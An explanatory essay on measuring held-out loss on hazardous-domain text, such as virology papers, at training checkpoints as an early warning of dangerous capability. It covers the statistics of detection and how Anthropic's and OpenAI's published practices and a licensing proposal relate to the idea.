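# Loss on held-out hazardous-domain text as an early warning during language model training

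## What is measured, and why average loss is not enough

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Developers make these models mostly by pretraining, a long training run on a very large body of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, that change as the model learns from the data. At each step, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, then adjusts the parameters to make those tokens slightly more probable. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints.

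Hazardous-domain loss measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of unseen texts from a field whose knowledge could help someone cause mass harm, such as virology or exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of flaws in software). A developer can compute it at each checkpoint. If it falls faster than expected, the model may be learning the field. The developer would find this out during training, using little compute, and possibly before it shows up in any benchmark results. No published scheme appears to implement the whole idea, though most of its components are ordinary.

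### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.6. Lower loss means better prediction, and pretraining reduces loss on the training text. For monitoring, developers compute loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training, because a model can also predict training text well if it has memorised it.

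Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair draw among seven tokens. Bits per byte spreads the same total loss over the bytes of the text, a byte being the storage that one plain English letter takes up. The conversion, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

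In an invented example, a model's tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits a 4,000-byte passage into 1,000 tokens, and the model's loss on the passage is 2.0 nats per token. The perplexity is $e^{2.0}$, about 7.4. Dividing 2.0 by $\ln 2$ gives 2.89 bits per token, which is 0.72 bits per byte at four bytes per token.

Bytes matter when comparing models with different tokenisers. Suppose a second model's tokeniser cuts the same passage into 1,250 smaller tokens, and the model gives the whole passage the same probability as the first model does. The total loss is 2,000 nats for both, but the second model's loss per token is 1.6, which looks like a clear improvement. Both models score 0.72 bits per byte. A common open-source testing tool, lm-eval, reports bits per byte for this reason, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024).

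Measuring loss per byte corrects for differences between tokenisers less well than many researchers assume. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) studied untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary cuts text into fewer tokens but raises the loss on each token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained models had the lowest loss per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenisers, both with 200,000 tokens, left untrained models 0.88 bits per byte apart, which is more than the entire loss in the invented passage above. This does not affect comparisons within one training run, because the tokeniser stays the same, but it would affect comparisons between different companies' figures. In *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of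 English text and code, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to fix the vocabulary where possible and otherwise to measure loss per byte.

### One measurement, step by step

The developer needs two collections of text. The first, the reference corpus, is a fixed set of hazardous-domain text on which to compute loss. The second comes from a control domain, a harmless field of similar style and difficulty. For virology, the control domain might be plant physiology.

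1. The developer freezes both collections and removes every copy of them from the training data. For *Paloma*, Magnusson and colleagues searched the training data for paragraphs that also occurred in the evaluation texts and threw out any training document that contained one. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain. They did not attempt this for code, where lines are short and recur everywhere, so a reference corpus on exploit development would be harder to keep clean than one on virology.
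2. At each checkpoint the developer runs the texts through the model and records the loss. The model writes nothing. It only outputs probabilities for text that already exists.
3. The developer compares the hazardous-domain loss with the loss on the control domain, and with the same comparison at earlier checkpoints.
4. If the difference crosses a threshold chosen in advance, the developer runs full capability tests. The loss decides only when to test.

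Developers already carry out the first two steps on harmless text. For OLMo 3, an open model, they used a validation set of 18,523 documents drawn from web pages, books, academic papers, Reddit, program code and Wikipedia. Scoring such text adds very little computation. By the usual approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and scoring takes about two. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, scoring a million tokens at each of 1,000 checkpoints would add roughly 0.003% to the training computation.

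The control domain is there because loss falls on nearly everything as training proceeds. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, supply a way to write the comparison down. They trained 255 models of different sizes and, in place of the error on one kind of text, followed the ratio of two errors as the training compute $F$ grew:

$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{treatment}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

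Here $\gamma$ is the initial gap, and a negative $\Delta\beta$ means that loss falls faster on the treatment text than on the baseline. If the hazardous field is the treatment and the control domain is the baseline, $\Delta\beta$ is very nearly the quantity a monitor would need.

In their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, one set of models' loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 bits per byte on science and engineering questions as compute rose a hundredfold, and from 3.16 to a projected 1.61 on humanities questions. The gap nearly closed with no change in the training mixture, because the models were larger and trained on more text. The gap between a hazardous field and its control domain could shrink in the same way, so a developer would have to know how it behaved in earlier or smaller runs before calling any change unusual.

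The training schedule and document length can also create differences in loss that look like a signal. Developers usually shrink the parameter adjustments towards the end of a run, and loss drops as they do so. Magnusson and colleagues therefore advise comparing checkpoints from different runs only at the same fraction of the training schedule. In their data, short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexity and long threads from the forum 4chan had lower perplexity, largely because a long document gives the model more context to predict from, so a control domain of short abstracts would be a poor match for a reference corpus of long protocols.

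### What the average hides

Every developer watches the average loss on a broad held-out set, and one might hope that a dangerous field would show up there. It would not, and the arithmetic is short. If a field makes up a share $w$ of the text, a change in the loss on that field moves the average by

$$\Delta L_{\text{average}} = w \times \Delta L_{\text{field}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the field is 0.01% of the text and its loss falls by 0.4 nats. The average then falls by only 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.00004 nats. Yet a fall of 0.4 nats is a large change within the field. The typical probability on the correct token rises by about half, and perplexity drops by a third. An improvement of only 0.001 nats on everything else would move the average 25 times as far. A separate reference corpus removes this dilution by making $w$, the field's share of the text, equal to one. How small a fall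 can then be distinguished from noise is a separate statistical question.

Real averages hide much larger differences. Magnusson and colleagues found a model with a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of arXiv papers and 14 on an overlapping collection of academic papers. The gap arose because the first collection kept large amounts of typesetting code, which was rare in the model's training data, while the second had been processed differently. Measuring loss by domain can therefore reveal differences that the average hides, but a domain's loss reflects formatting as well as knowledge, and Magnusson and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of skill.

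Some dilution remains within the reference corpus too, because most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English. In one model that Magnusson and colleagues examined, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss because those words are so common. If one token in twenty carries the specialist content (again an invented figure) and the loss on those tokens falls by 0.4 nats, the loss on the whole corpus falls by 0.02. One way to reduce this dilution is to weight the tokens. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, scored 18 models on expert-written or model-written solutions to hard problems and tried 80 ways of summarising the probabilities. When they limited themselves to a single summary, they most often selected the share of tokens that the model guessed correctly, with rare tokens counting for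 more. Plain loss on general web text ranked the models poorly.

### Why benchmarks can warn late

The standard way to find out whether a model can do something is to set it problems and count the right answers. Such a score is a pass-or-fail metric, since each answer earns one point or none. Loss is a continuous metric, which registers any change in probability however small. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how far the two can diverge. If the loss per token is $L$, the probability of getting one token right is $e^{-L}$, and the probability of getting $k$ tokens right in a row is about $e^{-kL}$. That treats the tokens as independent, which they are not, but the shape of the result survives. For an answer of ten tokens:

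| Loss per token (nats) | Probability of each correct token | Probability that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

A drop in loss from 1.0 to 0.5 reflects a great deal of learning, but the model would most likely score zero on a hundred-question benchmark both before and after the drop.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide progress. The model scores a point only if it gives the right option more probability than every wrong one, so the right option can rise from 5% to 24% without earning a point if a wrong option stays at 30%. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this effect on a set of science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the right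 answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they measured that probability relative to the other options, only 40% of the questions did, and scoring by accuracy weakened the correlation further. The cause was the probability on the wrong options, which compute does not predict well. This is equally a limitation of loss on the right answer, which is smooth partly because it leaves out how the right answer compares with the wrong options, and that comparison determines whether the model answers correctly.

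*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) gives some evidence of how early a continuous metric could give warning. Billa trained small models on eight artificial tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and saved checkpoints densely. The log-probability of the right answer crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%, when accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. Billa reasonably concludes that the earlier crossing does not count as having the ability, but an early warning only has to come before the ability. The more serious limitation is that the models had at most 151 million parameters and the metric was the probability of specific answers to the task being tested, whereas a corpus of virology papers is a much looser stand-in for a dangerous task.

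Some sudden jumps remain even under a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two exam benchmarks stayed flat until general pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then the scores rose. The probability of the correct answer followed the same pattern. For abilities of this kind, loss on the answers would give little more warning than accuracy does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports more generally that researchers can predict aggregate loss before training begins, but can't extrapolate individual capabilities the same way because of abrupt transitions.

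The tests that matter most for safety are also slow. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) brought 153 novices into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to see whether AI helped them with the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The sessions ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. No developer could repeat a study like this at every checkpoint.

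Most capability tests also need a tuned model. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so the developer has to train a copy further before testing it, and the wrong sort of training spoils the result. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that refusals lowered scores on several biological and chemical tests, so it took those scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. The company tests several snapshots during training, but it may skip the most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier. A developer can compute loss on the raw checkpoint within minutes, without tuning the model or needing it to answer questions.

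### Three claims

Hazardous-domain loss could serve as a warning only if it meets three conditions. First, it must change early enough to give developers time to act before the model passes a capability test. This lead time can be measured in training compute or calendar time. Second, it must track the capability that matters. A model could become good at predicting the text of virology papers while remaining of little use to anyone working in a laboratory. Third, developers must be able to measure the loss and share the figures safely, even though measuring it requires a collection of the very texts they least want to circulate.

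## What developers and policy researchers have proposed or practised

Developers have published two uses of loss that resemble an early warning. OpenAI forecast loss to check that a very large training run would go as planned, and Anthropic named loss as a way to decide when a model was due for safety tests. Neither use involves monitoring loss on hazardous text for signs of danger. The closest published proposal to that is a plan that was in Anthropic's policy from 2024 until early 2026.

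### Forecasting the loss of a large model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of loss on one kind of text. A model as large as GPT-4 is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted training methods whose results on small models would carry over to the large one. As a check, its researchers took a large body of the company's own program code, none of it in the training data, and forecast how well GPT-4 would predict it. They trained smaller models by the same methods, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to the final losses:

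$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. In an invented example, suppose the large model has $C = 1$, and three small models with $C = 10^{-8}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$ finish with losses of 4.15, 2.99 and 2.26. The curve through those points has $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.1$ and $c = 1$, so the forecast loss for the large model is 1.50. OpenAI made its real forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from the run, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it.

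OpenAI fitted a curve to finished models to forecast another model's loss on OpenAI's own code at the end of training. A developer could fit the same kind of curve to loss on virology papers. However, a monitor needs an expected value at every checkpoint to judge whether a fall in loss is unusual. A curve fitted to finished models does not supply one, because loss partway through a run also depends on the training schedule. OpenAI chose its own code because it was convenient and plentiful, not for safety reasons, and used loss because it was less noisy than other measures.

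The company did want to forecast capabilities as well, partly for the sake of safety decisions. It chose HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, and used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each problem the researchers estimated the pass rate, meaning the share of a model's attempts that succeed, and they found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute:

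$$-\text{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems in the HumanEval coding benchmark, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered predictions of GPT-4's performance before training finished. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

Very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate, so the researchers applied the method only to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore has no data on dangerous tasks at which small models never succeed, which is where a developer most needs a warning. Loss can still be measured in those cases, and this is the best argument for using it. OpenAI also reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect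 until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

### Using loss to decide when to test

In September 2023, Anthropic gave loss a small formal role in safety through version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the security measures each would require. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the measures were ready. Tests for these capabilities are slow and usually require fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), so the company committed to running them every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even if that rise came mid-training.

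Effective compute is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to train an equally good model without recent improvements in technique. If a new method achieves with one unit of compute what used to take three, the effective compute is three units. Developers have to infer it from the model's performance, and Anthropic's example of a measure to track was "cross-entropy loss on a test set". Converting a loss into a multiple of compute adds errors.

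The company also designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer. Suppose a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of 60 units, so the tests start to trigger at 10. In the worst case, the company tests the model just before it reaches 10 and finds nothing. The next tests, due just before effective compute is four times higher, at 40, trigger when it can grow only another 1.5 times before the model becomes dangerous. If effective compute grows at a constant rate and the model took 40 days to reach the second round of tests, it would become dangerous 20 days later.

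Anthropic wanted that margin so that training could continue during testing. The margin is thin for the slowest tests, such as the eight-week laboratory study by Hong and colleagues.

The company used loss to track a model's general progress and decide when to test for dangerous capabilities. If loss was measured on a broad test set, progress in virology alone would hardly have changed it. The capability testing could begin with a simple multiple-choice exam, followed by a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well.

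Google DeepMind adopted a similar design in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024. It aimed to run "early warning evaluations" after every sixfold rise in effective compute. Later versions of the framework add an alert threshold, a score meant to signal that a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The warning comes from scores on capability tests, and loss could at most affect when the tests are run.

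### What Anthropic kept and dropped

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy. The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. More importantly, staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. They had relied on observation and rough estimates because the company's techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

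A sixfold buffer is a claim about lead time, meaning how much more compute separates a test result from a dangerous capability. Anthropic could not support the number, even though it had the models, the tests and a strong reason to find out. A developer who wanted to attach a lead time to a fall in hazardous-domain loss would face the same problem, and loss is a less direct measure of the capability than a test result.

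Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the fixed buffer but kept the fourfold trigger, which lasted until a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

| Version | What makes a full assessment due | Fixed buffer | Measure of progress during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Sixfold | Loss on a test set, as an example |
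| 2.0, October 2024 | A fourfold rise, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods | None | Planned: performance on datasets relevant to the dangerous capabilities |
| 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0 | None | As in 2.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Three to six months, or sooner for some markedly more capable or riskier models in use | None | None specified |

The published measure most similar to hazardous-domain loss appeared in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a footnote, the company said it planned to "track Effective Compute during pretraining on a weighted aggregation of datasets" relevant to its capability thresholds, such as those on coding and science. One threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A fourfold rise in Effective Compute would lead to full tests, which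 the company hoped to finish within about a month.

Anthropic could also use the measure to decide when to pause a training run. If it had a model that needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it would monitor the capabilities of any new model during pretraining and pause training once the new model was as capable as the existing one.

The plan still differed from a hazardous-domain monitor. Anthropic wrote of "performance", which could mean loss or task scores. Coding and science are very broad fields, and combining the datasets would bring back some of the dilution that a separate reference corpus removes. The plan also had no control domain. Anthropic called the matter an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Anthropic repeated the footnote in version 2.2 but does not appear to have published any results from the plan.

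The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the effective-compute trigger, which is absent from both version 3.1, dated April, and version 3.4. A footnote still uses a related phrase, "effective scaleup", to describe the pace of AI progress as a whole. If compute and efficiency each improve threefold in a year, the effective scaleup is ninefold, and twice that pace would mean 81-fold. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on models it has deployed to the public and some it uses internally. These reports do not have to cover models still in pretraining, although the company continues to test snapshots of models during training.

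The policy's changelog gives no specific reason for dropping the trigger, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, discuss the main changes without mentioning it. They report that Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very costly measures or even pause, which gave it an incentive not to make the declaration. That concern applies to any automatic trigger. A loss threshold would leave less room for judgement once the loss was measured, but the developer would still choose the texts, how to weight them and where to set the threshold, and the same incentive would apply to those choices.

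Williams and Freund also note that the rewrite removed cyber operations, which earlier versions of the policy had listed for continuing assessment. A reference corpus on exploit development would therefore not inform any dedicated threshold in the policy, but one on virology still would.

### Comparing checkpoints with a forecast

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for the largest models, based mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before training any model above a compute threshold, tentatively $10^{26}$ operations. Its application would include checkpoint capability estimates, which are predictions of the model's scores, for example on benchmarks, at set points in training, each with a tolerance range. During the run, the company would fine-tune and test the checkpoints, and the regulator would compare the results with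 the predictions.

If a result fell outside its predicted range, the company would have to revise its later estimates. If the new estimates pointed to a much more capable model, the regulator would require stronger security. In an extreme case, such as a model that already matches the best in existence a third of the way through training and still has a lot of improvement to come, the regulator could stop the run. It would not insist on an explanation for the surprise, since the company may not have one, but it could be somewhat reassured if the revised predictions came true.

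The scheme would give companies a reason to forecast honestly, because a company that guesses too high pays for security it does not need and one that guesses too low risks a pause. A company could avoid this trade-off with a wide tolerance range, which the proposal would sometimes allow for an especially novel model, as long as the company adjusts its estimates during training. The protection the scheme offers would depend heavily on how often the regulator allowed wide ranges.

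In this proposal, loss is an input to the forecasts. A company could use a scaling law like OpenAI's to predict the loss at a checkpoint, then convert that loss into a predicted benchmark score using the relationship between loss and scores in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that this would not necessarily reveal abilities that have yet to emerge. Someone has to observe the relationship between loss and a score in earlier models before a company can use it to predict a later model's score.

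The proposal also recommends testing in layers, with light tests run very often, more demanding ones less often, and the full set at regular intervals. Hazardous-domain loss would suit the lightest layer.

When a training run departs from its forecast, the developer has misjudged it and has good reason to look closer. The departure doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and a model could also become dangerous exactly as forecast. *Certified Safe* addresses that possibility by using the forecast to set security requirements before training starts. A loss monitor would likewise need both an alert for when the loss departs from its forecast and a fixed level that triggers full tests even if the developer expected the loss to reach it. The proposal presents checkpoint estimation as a new mechanism and calls for research on its reliability.

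### Loss on hazardous text as a warning

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to track loss on biological, chemical or cyber text during training as a warning of dangerous capability, and no developer appears to report this loss for a frontier model. This is only weak evidence about what companies do in private. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety, and a company could easily have biology papers in an internal validation set without mentioning it.

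The published methods could be combined without much new engineering. A developer could fit a curve like OpenAI's to the losses of small models on a virology corpus and a control domain, use their checkpoints to estimate the losses to expect partway through a run, and register the expected gap between the two domains, with a tolerance range, before training the large model. If the gap fell outside that range, the developer would run the full tests earlier than planned. The published methods do not specify how wide the range should be. OpenAI reported an accurate forecast without stating a margin of error, Anthropic gave up on a fixed buffer, and *Certified Safe* leaves the company to propose a tolerance and the regulator to accept it.

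## How small a change the measure can detect, and what calibration would require

A tolerance range has to be wider than the measurement noise, most of which a developer can estimate before training starts. In principle, the measure can detect a change of 0.01 or 0.02 nats with a few hundred documents. Calibration is much harder. It requires estimating how often a model that sets off the alarm has the dangerous capability, and that takes many training runs, some of which produce dangerous models.

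### The excess fall

The quantity to test is the fall in hazardous-domain loss beyond what the control domain's fall predicts. Let $H_t$ be the loss on the reference corpus at checkpoint $t$, let $K_t$ be the loss on the control domain, and let checkpoint 0 be an earlier one that serves for comparison. The excess fall is

$$S_t = (H_0 - H_t) - b\,(K_0 - K_t)$$

Here $b$ is the number of nats by which hazardous-domain loss normally falls when control-domain loss falls by one nat. If control-domain loss has fallen by 0.10 nats and $b$ is 1.1, the developer expects hazardous-domain loss to fall by 0.11 nats. If it actually falls by 0.135 nats, the excess is 0.025 nats.

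The developer has to estimate $b$ from earlier or smaller runs, and it can be far from one. In Held and colleagues' exam results, $b$ is about 1.7 for humanities questions measured against science questions. A monitor with $b$ set to one would have shown an excess of 0.66 bits per byte when nothing unusual had happened. Relative loss can also change between closely matched texts. When Held and colleagues compared written English from ten countries, the loss on some varieties rose or fell by up to 0.9% relative to US English for each tenfold increase in compute. At a loss of 2 nats, that is a change of 0.018 nats. They interpret such a trend only if its direction holds up in a bootstrap test, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the data.

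An error of 0.1 in $b$ creates a false excess of 0.01 nats for every 0.1 nats that the control-domain loss falls. Comparing nearby checkpoints keeps this error small but can miss a slow change. An excess of 0.002 nats per checkpoint would be indistinguishable from noise at each step, yet it would add up to 0.2 nats after a hundred checkpoints. It therefore makes sense to compare each checkpoint with both a recent one and a much earlier one.

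### A worked example with 500 documents

In a hypothetical example, a reference corpus has 500 documents, and the changes in loss on each document between two checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.10 nats. The standard error of the average change, which is the typical size of its chance error, is $0.10/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.0045 nats.

The developer wants an alarm that goes off by chance only 5% of the time when there is no real excess. That puts the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or 0.0074 nats. A real excess of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the real excess has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger:

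$$\delta = (1.645 + 0.842) \times \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.011 \text{ nats}$$

The chance error here comes from the choice of documents. The loss on these 500 papers is exact, but another 500 papers from the same field might show a different change. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training curve hides this error completely, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. A smooth curve of hazardous-domain loss therefore doesn't show that the measurement is precise.

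The calculation also depends on scoring the same documents at each checkpoint, because documents differ much more in difficulty than in how much their loss changes. If their losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and the developer scored a fresh random sample of 500 at each checkpoint, the smallest detectable change would be 0.079 nats, seven times larger than with the same documents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same paired comparison for exam questions, where small differences are hard to detect. On Miller's assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models. By the same formula, a 200-question virology exam could detect only differences of about 6.6 points or more.

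Repeated testing requires a higher alarm threshold. If errors were independent and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, there would be a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checkpoints. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 100, which raises the threshold to 3.29 standard errors and the detectable excess to about 0.0185 nats. This is stricter than necessary, because the checkpoints are tested on the same documents and their errors are correlated. A developer with records of earlier harmless runs could instead set the threshold so that only 5% of those runs would have crossed it.

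### Why documents are the unit

Predictions for tokens in the same paper improve together, so the million tokens in the 500 documents (2,000 each) can't be counted as independent observations. A model that has learned about a particular virus will better predict its name, its genes and the usual laboratory methods throughout the paper. If the change per token has a standard deviation of 1 nat, treating the tokens as independent would give a standard error of 0.001, less than a quarter of the correct figure. Miller found the same problem in DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

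Documents can also be too closely related to count as independent. Suppose the 500 papers come from 100 laboratories, five from each, and the changes in loss on papers from the same laboratory have a correlation of 0.5. The 500 papers then carry as much information as about 167 independent papers. The control domain adds its own error, which this example does not yet include.

| Version of the example | Smallest detectable excess (nats) |
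|---|---|
| One comparison, 500 independent documents, no error in the control domain | 0.0111 |
| Control domain of the same size and spread, with $b = 1$ | 0.0157 |
| 100 checkpoints | 0.0185 |
| Five related papers from each laboratory | 0.0193 |
| All three complications, in both domains | 0.0453 |

The control domain's share of the sampling error is easy to remove, because harmless text is plentiful and scoring a control corpus ten times as large takes very little compute. Enlarging the hazardous corpus, however, gives the developer more documents to guard.

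Random differences between training runs matter because the developer estimates $b$ and the expected curve from other runs. In small models, these differences are about as large as the signal. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained the same 300-million-parameter model five times with different random starting values and data order, and the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.008 nats. Two runs of a 191-million-parameter model in *Loopback Transformer* (2026) ended 0.009 nats apart. Larger runs seem to vary much less. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters three times each on a trillion tokens, and the validation losses within each trio differed by at most 0.064%, or about 0.001 nats at a loss of 2 nats. These figures are for broad validation sets, but loss on a narrow field that appears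 in few training documents could vary more.

### What a fall is worth in compute

A change of 0.02 nats means little to anyone deciding whether to test a model, so it helps to convert it to compute. OpenAI's forecasting curve split the loss into a part that more compute can remove and a part that would always remain. Call the removable part $R$. If $R$ shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, then

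$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^{1/0.05} = \left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^{20}$$

A 5% fall in $R$ therefore corresponds to $1/0.95^{20}$, or about 2.8, times the compute. The fourfold increase in effective compute that used to trigger Anthropic's tests corresponds to a fall of about 6.7% in $R$.

Suppose the hazardous-domain loss is 2.0 nats, of which 1.2 would remain however much compute was used. The fourfold step in compute then lowers the loss by 0.054 nats. The smallest detectable excess in the table, 0.0111 nats, is the improvement expected from 1.3 times the compute, and the largest, 0.0453 nats, is the improvement expected from 3.2 times. Even with all three complications, the measure could detect a lead smaller than the fourfold step, so chance error in the choice of documents is not the main obstacle.

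The conversion to compute is sensitive to errors because the power of 20 magnifies them. A fall of 0.04 nats corresponds to 2.8 times the compute if 1.2 nats of loss would always remain, but to 5.3 times if the true figure is 1.5, and 2.1 times if it is 0.9. Nobody can measure this remaining loss directly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to separate samples of 128 small training runs each. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the remaining loss varied widely.

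The exponent also differs between subjects. If we ignore the remainder, the figures from Held and colleagues imply exponents of about 0.10 for science questions and 0.15 for humanities. A 5% fall in loss would then correspond to only 1.7 times the compute for science and 1.4 times for humanities. A developer should set thresholds in nats and give any compute equivalent as a range.

### Falls with other causes

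Larger errors come from changes in training that move the loss for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. The most predictable is a change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment. In *IMU-1* (2026), a model trained at a constant rate ended at a loss of 3.188 nats, while one whose rate came down over the last fifth of training ended at 3.125. The difference of 0.063 nats is more than five times the detectable change in the basic example.

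The control domain removes this effect only if both domains respond equally, and they may not. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) finds that, in models that handle both text and images, the gain from lowering the learning rate grew with model size on plain text but not on image captions. When Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, lengthened the periods of low learning rate in an 8-billion-parameter run, loss fell on encyclopedia and academic text but rose on Reddit, Twitter and 4chan posts. The loss rose because some of the evaluation texts ended with a space, the training data did not, and at a low learning rate the model gave those final spaces less probability.

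A developer can correct for the schedule by predicting its effect. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, describe the loss at step $s$ as

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

where $S_1$ adds up the learning rates used so far, $S_2$ measures how much the rate has come down, and the other letters are constants that the developer fits from one or two training curves. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) offers a more flexible version that needs fewer than three curves. For a monitor, the developer would fit the constants separately for the hazardous and control domains.

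Changes in the training mixture are harder to deal with, because part of the resulting fall in loss is real. A developer who adds biology papers halfway through a run should expect better predictions of virology text, and the model may well know more virology. But the new losses are no longer comparable with earlier measurements. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar capabilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same, and they warn that changing the data breaks this correspondence. In Marin's short trials, adding text from supposedly high-quality sources such as academic papers lowered the loss on similar held-out text but worsened general task performance, probably because the added text contained fewer passages in question-and-answer form. After a change of mixture, the developer has good reason to run capability tests but can no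 longer use the old value of $b$.

Leaked text alone can trigger an alarm. If ten of the 500 documents end up in the training data and the loss on each falls by 1 nat, the average falls by 0.02 nats, well over the threshold. The leak would hardly affect the median change, so the developer should look at the whole distribution of changes before acting on the mean. Near-duplicates are the more likely problem, because a search for exact matches can miss a paper's preprint or a review that copies its methods section.

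Leaks can also raise the loss. In a 32-billion-parameter run, Marin accidentally trained on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in a different format from the one its testing tool used. The model then assigned a much lower probability than before to the original format, which has special calculation tags, and scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. A similar leak in a reference corpus could hide a real gain in knowledge.

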